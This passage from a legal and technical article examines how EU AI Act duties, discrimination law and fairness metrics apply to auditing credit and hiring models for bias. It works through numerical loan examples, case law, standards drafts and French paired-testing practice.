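None of these articles gives a formula or a number. The Act does not define "bias", and words such as "likely", "appropriate" and "acceptable" do not specify how large a disparity is tolerable. To decide whether a bias could lead to prohibited discrimination, the auditor must check in the directives which grounds are protected in the relevant sector, whom to compare with whom, and whether the firm could justify the difference.

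If the bank can justify using its predictive-parity model, the gap in selection rates is not prohibited indirect discrimination, and Article 10's reference to prohibited discrimination does not by itself require the bank to reduce the gap. The bank therefore cannot finish the technical examination without assessing its legal defence. It would be unwise to rely on its own assessment and stop measuring the gap, because a judge may later disagree.

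An examination should also look beyond the grounds of discrimination in the equality directives, because Article 10 mentions fundamental rights separately. Article 21 of the EU Charter lists further grounds, such as social origin, language and property. It does not list place of residence, which French law protects, so an auditor in France has to add that ground from national law.

### Does Article 10 reach the model's outputs?

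Nearly all fairness measures compare a model's decisions or errors, but Article 10 concerns data sets. On Meding's strict reading, the examination required by Article 10(2)(f) covers only the training, validation and testing data, and Article 15(4) regulates outputs only where they feed back into a system that is still learning. Measures such as demographic parity and equal error rates would therefore not apply directly under Article 10. Ordinary discrimination law would still govern the outputs, so a provider that examined only its data might comply with the AI Act and still lose a discrimination case.

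Chhun and colleagues accept that the wording appears to cover only data, but argue that the duty must also concern outputs, or the decisions based on them, because it is about the effects of using the system. They also rely on the closing words of Article 10(2)(f), which single out cases where outputs influence later inputs.

The loan example supports this conclusion. All four models in the opening table could have been built from the records of the same 200 applicants, and examining those records would give the same result for each model. Yet one model has an impact ratio of 0.50 and another has a ratio of 1.00. Nobody can tell from the data alone which model is likely to lead to discrimination.

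The documentation rules also suggest that an audit must test the system in operation. Annex IV requires the provider to record the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", and a data set affects people only when a system uses it. The provider must also record the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it intends the system to be used. An auditor can obtain that figure only by running the system.

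Chhun and colleagues slightly overstate their case, though, when they say the duty can relate only to outputs, because some faults are visible only in the data. Suppose the bank's records wrongly show 10 of group B's 50 good borrowers as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records perfectly will accept 40 people from B and refuse the 10. A test against the same records will find no errors in either group, although the model has refused a fifth of B's good borrowers.

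Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, studied faults of this kind experimentally. They altered the training data in seven well-known data sets, five containing tables of personal records and two containing medical images. They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's outcomes from favourable to unfavourable, and strengthened or weakened the proxies. They then tested the resulting models on unaltered data.

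Removing members of the disadvantaged group from the training data did less harm than researchers commonly assume. Wrong outcomes combined with proxies could do far more. An auditor who only counts how many women or older people appear in the data may miss this more serious problem. The researchers who found this also had test data they could treat as correct, which a real auditor lacks.

The strict reading is still arguable from the wording, and the courts have not had a chance to settle it because the duty does not yet apply. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which may help. In the meantime, an auditor has little reason to test only the data, because Article 9 and Annex IV require attention to the system's effects in any case, and a discrimination claim will depend on those effects.

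### Documentation, impact assessments and outside access

For most Annex III systems, including credit scores, the provider assesses its own compliance. No outside body has to approve the bias examination before launch, so the provider's technical documentation is usually the only evidence that it took place. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, this documentation must describe the testing procedures and the main characteristics of the data, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

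Article 27 adds an assessment by the deployer, who knows better than a software vendor which people the system will affect. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to score individuals' credit or to price life and health insurance. Meding is wrong to write that it covers only public bodies. A private employer that screens CVs with AI is not covered unless it provides a public service.

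Before first use, the deployer must describe how and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and how it may harm them. The deployer must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if a risk becomes real, including how people can complain. It then notifies the authority that supervises AI systems on the market. Under the 2026 amendments, the deployer can reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, and the Commission's AI Office must supply a template questionnaire.

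Reusing that assessment saves work but may leave a gap. A data protection assessment might show that the bank stores applicants' ages lawfully but not include a comparison of refusal rates for older and younger people. The deployer would still have to add that comparison.

Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies, see documents that firms have drawn up under the Act. Under a 2026 amendment, a body requests these documents from the market surveillance authority, which must provide them without undue delay and obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. The body can request only documents it needs for its own mandate, and it keeps any power it has under other laws to ask a firm directly. If it cannot tell from the documents whether someone has infringed fundamental rights, it can ask the authority to organise a technical test of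 the system.

This power has applied since August 2026, but it will have limited use until firms have to produce the documents. After that, a firm should expect an equality body to read its audit report. Omitting an awkward finding, such as a strong proxy, would not protect the firm, because the technical documentation must cover discriminatory impacts and the authority can have the system tested.

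Providers must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If monitoring after launch shows that a high-risk system has caused unlawful discrimination, the provider must therefore report it, even if it has corrected the model.

### The European standard on bias

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing the standards, and their joint committee on AI is drafting one on bias, prEN 18283.

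*Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists an English draft dated November 2026. According to the abstract, the document covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias that results from how the algorithm is designed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the draft covers bias testing, fairness metrics and ways to reduce bias, and that the separate draft on data quality, prEN 18284, relies on it.

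The abstract does not name a preferred measure or threshold. It covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want, judged by their own specifications for the system. A lender may specify that it wants equal predictive values and accepts unequal selection rates, but that specification does not bind a court. Even a finished standard would create a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act, so a claimant could still prove discrimination under the directives.

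Meding adds that a standard cannot enlarge the Act. If Article 10 covers only data, a standard that requires tests of outputs may go beyond what the Act demands. Chhun and colleagues argue that because the standards apply to all sectors, they are unlikely to answer questions specific to banks and insurers.

An older document, CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), already describes ways to measure bias. It adopts an international technical report from 2021. Auditors can use it as a reference, but it is not a harmonised standard, and following it creates no presumption of compliance.

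The Commission first asked for AI standards in 2023, and DIN gives 5 November 2024 as the start of the bias project. The work is difficult partly because standards committees, which are used to questions such as how hot a toaster may get, have to translate fundamental rights into technical requirements. According to an analysis by the Commission's research centre, cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, no other product law of this type requires this. *Standardised bias?*, a commentary on the standards bodies, questions how far they can feasibly and legitimately settle such matters.

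The organisations have since tried to work faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional decision that lets them skip the final formal vote on an AI standard if the public consultation on the draft goes well. They would then leave the comments for the next version. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter12* (2025), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, also reports strict time limits for resolving comments. Objections to the first edition's treatment of fairness may therefore have to wait for the second.

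### Guidance from the financial supervisors

Banks and insurers have some sector-specific guidance in the meantime, but it does not settle which fairness measure to use. The ACPR paper by Chhun and colleagues draws on technical workshops that the French supervisor held with volunteer banks and insurers in spring and autumn 2025. The firms wanted the authorities to clarify what the rules on fairness required of them. The ACPR's technological risk unit then combined the discussions with a review of the research literature.

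Staff of the French data protection authority, the CNIL, commented on the draft, but the discussion paper does not represent the official position of the CNIL or the ACPR. A bank may cite the paper to show that it took a recognised approach to measures or thresholds, but not as a rule that the ACPR has adopted. The bank should also check whether the July 2026 consultation has led to a revised text.

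In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors on AI governance and risk management in insurance. It concerns AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor treats as high-risk, including the motor insurer's pricing model, which Annex III leaves out. The opinion explains how existing insurance law, including the duty to treat customers fairly, applies to these systems. It creates no new legal obligations and does not replace the AI Act's rules for life and health insurance.

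### What the written audit record must contain

The Act does not prescribe a single audit report. Articles 4a, 9, 10, 15 and 27 and Annex IV account for many of the entries below. The others are there because a firm accused of indirect discrimination has to prove its justification, and will struggle to reconstruct its reasons years later. Providers of high-risk systems must keep the technical documentation for ten years. A complete record should contain:

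1. The system's version, purpose and start date, the names of its provider and deployer, and the reasons for treating it as high-risk or not.
2. The decision that the system makes or influences, and the groups of people it is likely to affect.
3. The protected grounds examined, the law that protects each one, and the reason for leaving out any others.
4. The type of discrimination tested for, direct or indirect, and the people whom the auditor compared.
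5. The origin, period and size of each data set, the number of people from each group, and the way the firm recorded outcomes, including whose outcomes it does not know.
6. The proxies found, how strongly they reveal a protected ground, and the reason for keeping any that remain.
7. Any special category data used, why they were strictly necessary, and why other data would not have been enough.
8. Each fairness measure with its formula, the reason for choosing it, and the threshold, with the date on which the firm set it.
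9. The results as counts for each group as well as rates and ratios, with margins of error, including results on measures that the firm decided not to rely on.
10. The other models and cut-offs considered, with their accuracy, cost and disparities, and the reason for rejecting each.
11. Every correction made, with the results before and after it for all groups.
12. The risks that remain, and who accepted them and why.
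13. The plan for monitoring the system, including how the firm will prevent feedback loops and which changes will trigger a new test.
14. The test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

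## Choosing a measure that answers the legal claim

An audit record has to give a reason for each fairness measure, and the most useful reason is that the measure is relevant to something a party will have to prove. A discrimination claim has several elements, and evidence for one often doesn't settle the others. For example, selection rates can show that a lender's model disadvantages group B, but not whether the lender had a good enough reason to use the model.

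An auditor reports a fairness measure as evidence, while a developer may use the same measure as a target and adjust the model to meet it. Mathematical conflicts between measures limit which ones a developer can target together, but an auditor can still report them all.

### Which measure bears on which element

In a US disparate-treatment case, the claimant must prove that a protected ground led to worse treatment. Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in AI*, write that the claimant can do this by showing either that the ground was a "motivating factor" or that the decision would have been different without it. An auditor can test the second by changing only the protected ground in a person's file and running the model again.

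Machine-learning papers often define disparate treatment as any use of the protected ground by a model. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, object that courts look for discriminatory intent, which an algorithm cannot have. This objection is a good one when a model found a proxy by itself, but it is weaker when people deliberately give the model the protected ground. In Manhart, the Supreme Court held that charging women more was unlawful even though the employer relied on accurate life expectancies. An employer that enters sex into a pay formula is in much the same position.

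Hidden intent is harder to detect. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) points out that developers may choose variables because they correlate with group membership, and that the statistical effects will look the same as those of an unintended disparity. Comparing outputs therefore cannot separate the two cases, and the claimant needs design documents, emails or earlier versions of the model.

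In an EU direct-discrimination case the claimant need not prove intent, but must show less favourable treatment than someone in a comparable situation. Paired profiles test this one person at a time. Conditional demographic parity tests it for groups, by comparing selection rates only among people who share some factor R, such as an income band:

P(D = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(D = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every value r

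If a gap remains among applicants with the same income, debts and payment history, the protected ground or a proxy may be influencing the decision, or the auditor may have left out a relevant factor. The comparison can't be made if one of the factors being held equal is inseparable from the ground. For example, if only members of group B have a certain app on their phones, group A has nobody with the app to compare them with.

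Disparate impact and indirect discrimination claims both start from the effect of a neutral practice, so the first thing to compare is the groups' selection rates. Xiang and Raji stress that showing unequal outcomes is only the first step of a US case. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* adds that the four-fifths rule is a crude test even for that step, because it flags some practices that deserve no further scrutiny and misses others that do.

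The US claimant must also show that a particular practice caused the gap. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed to protect housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected variables nor close proxies. Xiang and Raji reply that the presence or absence of such variables does not show whether there is a causal connection. A more informative test is to remove the challenged variable or stage, run the selection again and measure how much the gap changes.

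They also point out that US law protects white people and men as well as minorities and women, although technical papers usually measure harm to one "disadvantaged" group. An auditor should therefore calculate each measure in both directions. The bank that accepts 65 people from each group refuses at least 15 good borrowers in A, who could also take a complaint to court.

| Element of the claim | Measure that supplies evidence | What the measure assumes | What remains unproved |
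|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment: worse treatment because of the ground | Decisions before and after changing the ground in the same file | The rest of the file can stay the same | Intent, if the model relies on proxies |
| Disparate impact: a practice causes a gap | Selection rates, impact ratio and statistical significance, with and without the practice | The auditor has the right pool of applicants and can isolate the practice | Whether the practice is justified |
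| Disparate impact: business necessity | Accuracy in each group, predictive parity, error rates | The recorded outcome is reliable and relevant to the job or loan | Whether another practice would work as well |
| Disparate impact: a better alternative | Selection rates, accuracy and cost of several models | The models faced the same test data | Whether the employer refused to adopt it |
| Direct discrimination: worse treatment in a comparable situation, on a protected ground | Paired profiles, conditional demographic parity, strength of proxies | The shared factors define a comparable situation and are not themselves stand-ins for the ground | The reason for the treatment, if a proxy is imperfect |
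| Indirect discrimination: particular disadvantage | Selection rates and refusal rates among everyone the practice affects | The figures cover enough people and are not a chance effect | Whether the practice is justified |
| Indirect discrimination: objective justification | Predictive parity, error rates, conditional demographic parity, comparison with other models | The recorded outcome and the shared factors are themselves free of discrimination | Whether the aim is legitimate and outweighs the harm |

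Conditional demographic parity appears twice in the table because whether an auditor may hold a factor constant depends on the claim. In a direct-discrimination case, the claimant has to show, among other things, that the people compared are similar. In an indirect-discrimination case, it is usually up to the respondent to raise a difference between the groups as part of the defence.

### When an auditor may hold a factor constant

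Suppose a lender accepts 80% of applicants with permanent jobs and 30% of those with temporary jobs, regardless of group. Each group has 100 applicants, and 80 in group A and 40 in group B have permanent jobs.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Temporary staff accepted | 6 of 20 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 1.00 |
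| All applicants accepted | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.71 |

The lender can show that it treats applicants with the same type of contract alike, but a claimant from group B can correctly object that it refuses half of B and less than a third of A. They agree on the figures and disagree about whether the lender may use contract type to decide who gets a loan, which is the question of justification.

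A comparison that holds the challenged criterion constant will show no disparity if the firm applies that criterion uniformly. In Bilka, the German case about pensions for part-time staff, women and men who had worked full time for long enough to qualify had the same access to the pension, so a comparison confined to them would have shown no disparity. The Court of Justice instead considered women's and men's chances of working full time.

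The choice of comparison also determines what each side must prove. If the court starts from the overall selection rates, the lender must show that using contract type is appropriate and necessary. If the court compares only people with the same type of contract, the claimant has shown no disadvantage and the lender does not have to justify its criterion. The Court's 2022 ruling on Spanish domestic workers supports the overall comparison, because the Court left differences between the groups to the justification stage.

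To justify the criterion, the lender would need evidence about repayment. Suppose 90% of permanent staff and 60% of temporary staff repay, in both groups. Contract type then helps to predict repayment, which supports the argument that the criterion is appropriate. But suppose half of the temporary staff in each group have a clean payment record, and 90% of them repay, against 30% of the other half. The lender could accept temporary staff with clean records at the same 80% rate as permanent staff and leave everything else unchanged. It would then accept 75 people from A and 65 from B, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.71 to 0.87. A European lender would have to explain why it did not do this, whereas in a US housing case the claimant would have to propose it.

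Other factors are easier to defend. In equal pay cases, the law limits the comparison to people who do equal work. In Wards Cove, the US Supreme Court limited the comparison to people qualified for the jobs. If nobody disputes that a bus driver needs a licence, an auditor can reasonably leave unlicensed applicants out of the comparison.

Controlling for factors that the firm produced needs more care. In Connecticut v. Teal, an auditor who held the written test result constant would have found an advantage for Black candidates and missed the test's effect on the 22 Black candidates who failed it. Performance ratings and an earlier model's risk grades raise the same problem.

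A factor that an auditor controls for may also be a protected ground. Place of residence is one in France, so an auditor who compares only people with the same postcode leaves out differences between postcodes that the lender may have to justify.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led the government to resign in January 2021, shows how a factor can look relevant and still be unnecessary. Weerts and colleagues report that the tax administration used Dutch citizenship as a risk factor in detecting fraud. The data protection authority noted that eligibility did not depend on citizenship alone, since a foreign parent could qualify through lawful residence. The administration could have checked whether applicants were Dutch, were EU citizens registered in a Dutch municipality, or held a valid residence permit. The authority found the factor unnecessary by comparing it with the rules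 for the benefit, a comparison that is not part of any fairness measure.

### Conditional demographic disparity as a common baseline

Wachter and colleagues propose that European courts, regulators and firms adopt a standard set of statistics based on this kind of comparison, which they call conditional demographic disparity. They want companies to produce these statistics routinely because individual claimants rarely have the resources to compile them.

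They start from a flaw in how the Court of Justice has sometimes compared groups. They identify an implicit test, which they call "negative dominance", under which a policy is a problem only if members of the protected group make up most of the people it disadvantages. This works tolerably well for women, who are about half the population, but fails minorities. In their example, a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and its policy harms all 10 Black employees. Under negative dominance, the company has nothing to justify if the policy also harms 10 white employees. If the court compared rates of harm instead, the disparity would disappear only if the policy harmed all 100 white employees.

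They also consider an employer that refuses to hire men with beards. About 37% of British men have facial hair and about 0.8% of the population of England and Wales is Sikh, so even if the rule excluded every Sikh man, Sikhs would make up only about 2% of the men excluded. The Court's 2024 ruling on dialysis staff supports their criticism, because the Court compared the proportions of women and men who were disadvantaged.

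Wachter and colleagues prefer to compare the protected group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted. For each value r of the shared factor, there is a disparity against group B if

P(G = B | D = 0, R = r) > P(G = B | D = 1, R = r)

This inequality holds exactly when B's selection rate is lower than A's. Let n be the number of applicants in a group and s its selection rate. The ratio of B to A is n<sub>B</sub>(1 − s<sub>B</sub>) / (n<sub>A</sub>(1 − s<sub>A</sub>)) among those refused and n<sub>B</sub>s<sub>B</sub> / (n<sub>A</sub>s<sub>A</sub>) among those accepted. The group sizes cancel when we compare the two ratios, and the first is larger if and only if s<sub>B</sub> is smaller than s<sub>A</sub>. In the contract example, B makes up 62.5% of those refused and 41.7% of those accepted overall, but the two shares are equal within each contract type, at 33.3%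 among permanent staff and 75% among temporary staff.

Wachter and colleagues take their main example from a 1975 study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university accepted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Wachter and colleagues use published figures for six departments, where women were 46% of those rejected and 32% of those admitted. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. When the departments' figures are averaged, weighted by their number of applicants, women make up 40% of those rejected and 42% of those admitted, a small difference in their favour.

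Holding the department constant makes sense if each department chose its own students, because the comparison then shows whether any department treated women worse. The comparison does not test how the university distributed places. If the university had funded fewer places in subjects that women preferred, a claimant could challenge that policy, and comparisons within departments would hide its effect. In the loan example, contract type is the lender's own criterion and does not identify who made the decision.

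Wachter and colleagues describe the departmental figures as offering a "justification" for the overall disparity, and that is how the figures should be used in an indirect-discrimination case. They leave the most difficult choices to judges, who must decide which factors are reasonable to hold constant, how large a disparity is acceptable and which population the rule affects. They also accept that their measure cannot establish that a disparity is illegal. The proposal is valuable as a format for presenting evidence, but using it to test whether a claimant has a case at all would be risky unless the overall figures came first and the firm had to defend each factor it held constant.

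Their figure, which is B's share of those refused minus its share of those accepted, has the further drawback of depending on the size of the group. Suppose a lender accepts 70% of the majority and 35% of a minority. If the two groups are the same size, the minority makes up 68% of those refused and 33% of those accepted, a gap of 35 percentage points. If the minority is 1% of applicants, the shares are 2.1% and 0.5%, and the gap is only 1.6 points, although the lender still accepts 35% of the minority. An audit should therefore report selection rates beside these shares. Selection rates are also closer to the comparison the Court made in Seymour-Smith.

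Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tested conditional demographic disparity on three well-known datasets, including COMPAS. They trained models with a constraint that pushed them towards demographic parity, then assessed the results using both demographic parity and conditional demographic disparity. The constraint performed differently on each dataset. They concluded that whether a decision is legally fair depends on the particular case and its legal justification. Their experiments therefore do not show that conditional demographic disparity can replace a judge's decision.

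### Error rates and predictive parity as evidence

*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) introduced the term "disparate mistreatment" for unequal error rates. It argues that comparing selection rates can be misleading when the true outcome is known, because equal selection may require a firm to turn away qualified people. It accepts that errors are hard to measure when the data contain only past human decisions, which may be wrong. This is sensible advice for someone designing a model, but courts compare selection rates even when reliable outcomes are available. They consider those outcomes later, when the firm justifies its practice.

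Disparate mistreatment is not a legal claim, despite its name. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) reported that no legal framework then supported it. Title VII, the EU equality directives and the French law of 2008 do not mention equal error rates or predictive parity. The closest US text is the definition of test unfairness in the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to repeal.

A Dutch case comes closer to accepting error rates as evidence. In 2022 a student complained that a face recognition check in her university's online exam software often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. As Weerts and colleagues report, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in an interim decision that her experience, together with research showing that such software works less well for some groups, was enough to presume indirect discrimination by race. The university then had to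 prove that it had not broken the law.

The ruling gives only limited support for comparing error rates in other fields. Every genuine student should pass an identity check, so every refusal of one is an error, and the false negative rate for these students equals their refusal rate. In lending, some applicants will default, so not every refusal is an error. The two rates can therefore differ, and a court would have to choose which one to compare.

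In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues for comparing errors across groups. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, because it shows whether a score means the same in both groups. She considers it ill-suited to measuring fairness, which usually concerns how we treat people. She instead compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. She thinks a difference in this ratio is reason to suspect that the data contain bias or that the model is compounding an earlier injustice, though the difference is not unfair in itself.

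The bank's predictive-parity model would raise that suspicion. In group A it wrongly accepts 4 defaulters and refuses 4 good borrowers, while in group B it wrongly accepts 2 and refuses 12. Its mistakes in A help and harm applicants equally often, but six out of seven mistakes in B harm them. An auditor who uses the ratio of false positives to false negatives must specify whether it compares numbers of people or error rates, since Hellman refers to both. The bank's equal-error-rate model has the same ratio of rates in both groups, but it makes 4 false positives and 8 false negatives in A, compared with 10 and 5 in B.

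Hellman acknowledges an objection from the computer scientists Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who argue that unequal error rates mean less than people think. To see why, suppose a stricter lender accepts all the applicants with permanent jobs and refuses all those with temporary ones. In both groups, 90% of those accepted repay, and 60% of those refused would have repaid, so the rule fully satisfies predictive parity.

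| Lender's rule | Accepted, A / B | Good borrowers refused, A / B | Defaulters accepted, A / B | Share of accepted who repay, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff only | 80 / 40 | 12 of 84 (14%) / 36 of 72 (50%) | 8 of 16 (50%) / 4 of 28 (14%) | 90% / 90% |
| Permanent staff and temporary staff with a clean record | 90 / 70 | 3 of 84 (4%) / 9 of 72 (13%) | 9 of 16 (56%) / 7 of 28 (25%) | 90% / 90% |

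Under the first rule, the lender refuses half of B's good borrowers but only 14% of A's. The gap arises entirely because a larger share of B's good borrowers have temporary jobs. The lender did not judge members of B more harshly than members of A with the same type of contract, so unequal error rates alone do not prove that a lender applied a stricter standard to one group.

The second rule shows why the gap is still worth investigating. The gap led the auditor to 36 good borrowers in B whom the lender could not distinguish from bad ones, and the lender can identify 27 of them from payment records. Under the second rule, the lender makes more loans at the same repayment rate, and the gap in refusals of good borrowers falls from 36 percentage points to 9. Hellman considers this remedy the most promising, since better predictions reduce the unfairness that concerns her. In court, the second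 rule would also be strong evidence that the first was unnecessary.

Hellman's distinction between belief and treatment also helps explain why predictive parity is relevant when a lender defends its score, but cannot resolve a complaint that the lender refuses too many members of B. To assess the defense, the court needs to know whether the lender had good reason to believe what the score indicated about those applicants. Evidence that the score predicts repayment equally well in both groups helps show that it is appropriate. If it predicts poorly for B, the lender's justification is weak for the people who are complaining.

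All of this depends on the recorded outcome. In 2017 Amazon was developing a recruitment tool that marked down CVs mentioning, for example, a women's chess team. The tool had learned from a history of hiring mostly men for technical jobs. Amazon says it never used the tool. Weerts and colleagues warn that a court might accept a model's accuracy on test data as a justification, even where the data reflect biased decisions. If the outcome is "hired in the past", equal error rates would show only that the tool copies old decisions equally well for men and women. An employer relying on such evidence would need an independent measure of job performance.

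### The French supervisor's three questions

The ACPR discussion paper contains the most detailed French guidance on choosing a measure. In it, Chhun and colleagues suggest that firms ask three questions in turn.

1. **Does any rule require demographic parity?** They find none for financial uses in France or the EU. They read Test-Achats as a ban on using sex to set insurance prices, not a requirement that men and women pay the same on average. Insurers may still use the type of car, place of residence or a driver's claims record where these are justified risk factors, and average premiums for men and women may therefore differ.
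2. **Do the groups differ significantly?** If base rates are far apart, they consider demographic parity unsuitable and recommend equal error rates or predictive parity. They favour predictive parity where the differences reflect risks that the firm may legitimately take into account, and equal error rates where the differences mainly reflect past bias or structural inequality.
3. **Which kind of reliability matters more?** Predictive parity suits a lender that gives priority to avoiding bad loans and over-indebtedness. Equal error rates suit one that gives priority to not excluding people who would repay.

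The reading of Test-Achats is convincing, but the paper contrasts it with a "requirement" of demographic parity that it says was traditional in US rules. US law has never required equal selection rates as such, because it has always let an employer try to justify a gap.

The second question also needs qualification, because an audit should include selection rates even when different base rates are a good reason not to make demographic parity the model's target. Claims of indirect discrimination typically arise when groups differ in some relevant way, as women and men did in Bilka in their chances of working full time. A bank that followed the advice and reported only predictive parity would be unprepared for the first thing a claimant has to show. Chhun and colleagues say it can be useful to examine several measures in succession, and a bank facing a legal claim should treat this as essential.

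Chhun and colleagues suggest that equal error rates can limit the effects of past inequality, while Weerts and colleagues say that using this measure means accepting the status quo, and both are partly right. If the repayment records are wrong, equal error rates will preserve the mistake, as Chhun and colleagues warn. If the records are right but reflect an unequal society, the measure leaves that inequality in place but prevents the model from adding to it. Under equal error rates, the selection gap is the repayment gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which cannot exceed one, so the selection gap cannot be larger than the repayment gap.

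Predictive parity offers no such protection. Chhun and colleagues describe a way to check this by comparing the gap in a model's outputs with the gap in a reference variable such as actual default. In their original example of 200 applicants, the repayment gap is 30 percentage points. The predictive-parity model widens it to a selection gap of 40 points, a perfect predictor keeps it at 30, and the model that accepts 76 and 55 people reduces it to 21. A lender has more to explain if its model widens the gap than if it only reproduces it.

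Showing that a disparity reflects an existing gap does not fully defend it. In Bilka, the store had to justify its rule even though it had not caused women to work part time. Weerts and colleagues discuss YS v NK, a case about a cut to large pensions that mainly affected older men. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court, reasoned that the cut was easier to justify because it did not worsen economic inequality between the sexes. But those men belonged to the group that had benefited from the inequality, while a member of group B who cannot get a loan because of an existing disadvantage belongs to the group it has harmed.

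Answering the third question requires a business decision. Prudence may be a legitimate aim, especially where it protects borrowers from debt, but stating that aim does not prove that the chosen model is necessary to achieve it. The bank would still have to compare the losses it avoids with the number of good borrowers it refuses in each group.

### Why no measure can settle the case in advance

Weerts and colleagues object to deriving a measure from the law through a fixed series of questions, because the law "is not a decision tree". European discrimination law has several purposes, including equal treatment, fair access to goods and jobs, and recognition of historical injustice. Demographic parity fits the view that a benefit should not depend on the recorded outcome, while equal error rates fit the view that the outcome may justify differences. The Court of Justice does not always state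 which conception of equality it applies. Xiang and Raji find a similar tension in US law between forbidding classification by race or sex and dismantling hierarchies between groups.

They are right that a firm cannot use a formula to know in advance that it will win, but some measures are still more defensible than others. The elements of each claim and the rules on the burden of proof are fairly stable, so an auditor can use them to work out where a given figure is relevant. The open questions are mostly how large the disadvantage must be, which factors a firm may rely on, and how to balance its interests against those of the people it refuses.

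That freedom can be abused. Meding describes "fairness hacking", in which users pick whichever measure makes their system look fair. A firm that tries enough combinations of factors to hold constant may also find one in which the disparity disappears. Conversely, an auditor who searches every combination for a disparity will find some by chance. Wachter and colleagues therefore advise testing a group in isolation only when there was convincing reason to suspect bias before anyone looked at the figures. The auditor should write down the legal claim, the measures and the factors before running the test, and label anything added afterwards as exploratory.

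## Testing individual cases with paired profiles

Paired testing, which compares two applicants who differ only in a protected ground, closely matches the French Penal Code's definition of discrimination. As Calvès (2007) explains in *Au service de la connaissance et du droit*, a woman who complains of discrimination is claiming that she would have got the job if she had been a man, so the court has to imagine her case with only her sex changed. Paired testing is an attempt to create that case in practice.

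### How testers check French employers and landlords

*Le test de discrimination, une méthodologie à respecter* (2020) is a guide to testing from the Défenseur des droits, France's equality body. For example, if a letting agency refuses someone a viewing, the applicant first checks that the flat is still on offer, then prepares a reference profile with a similar job and income but without the characteristic suspected of causing the refusal. The applicant writes first, and a similar message from the reference profile follows within the hour. If only the reference profile gets a viewing, the result supports a presumption of discrimination. The testers must not provoke the agency, and they need to keep the advertisement, the messages and a statement from an unrelated witness.

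The guide also covers online applications for credit and insurance, where testers complete every step for both profiles and save each screen. It advises against testing long or complex selection procedures, such as an employer's final choice after several interviews.

Researchers and the state use the same technique on a larger scale, with invented applicants only. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois* (Di Folco, 2024), a French Senate report, describes a state campaign that began in October 2018. Researchers sent 10,349 applications to the 40 large companies in the final analysis. Candidates with North African-sounding names received a reply 9.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the reference candidates, which gives an impact ratio of 0.74. Because the researchers had matched the candidates, differences in qualifications could not easily explain the gap. The government named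 seven companies, which publicly attacked the method. Di Folco concludes that such results cannot by themselves establish an organisation's practices.

Results also vary with the job and over time. franceinfo's *Les discriminations à l'embauche varient-elles en fonction du poste proposé ?* (2026) reports that employers are more inclined to discriminate when filling short fixed-term posts than permanent ones. In a housing study that Di Folco describes, researchers tested almost 170 letting agencies after sending them a letter about discrimination. Nine months later the agencies no longer treated the two candidates significantly differently, but the effect of the letter had faded by fifteen months.

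Published percentages need to be compared with care, because researchers calculate them in different ways. Suppose testers answer 1,000 job advertisements. Only the reference candidate gets an interview in 120 cases, only the other candidate in 50, both in 30 and neither in 800. The difference between 120 and 50 is 70, which is 7% of all the advertisements but 35% of the 200 that produced at least one interview. Calvès reports that American researchers have tended to use the first calculation, while the International Labour Office recommends the second.

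Some campaigns do not compare pairs. According to *Choisir un locataire sans discriminer* (Laassir, 2026), the anti-racism association SOS Racisme found in 2025 that 48% of 198 letting agencies accepted or facilitated racial discrimination. This wording suggests that the testers made a discriminatory request and recorded each agency's response, so the 48% probably does not measure a difference in treatment between two matched applicants.

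### What a paired test proves in court

Since 2006, Article 225-3-1 of the Penal Code has recognised that a tester can be a victim. The article still requires proof of the discriminatory behaviour, as its wording quoted in *Amendement n° 1032* shows (Hammadi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2016). In February 2015 the Court of Cassation refused to refer the article for constitutional review. It considered the rule compatible with the rights of the defence and a fair trial, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 675*. Associations still file criminal complaints after tests. Toulouse7's *Discrimination, SOS Racisme dépose 8 plaintes* (2026) reports eight complaints after a national round of tests at leisure venues.

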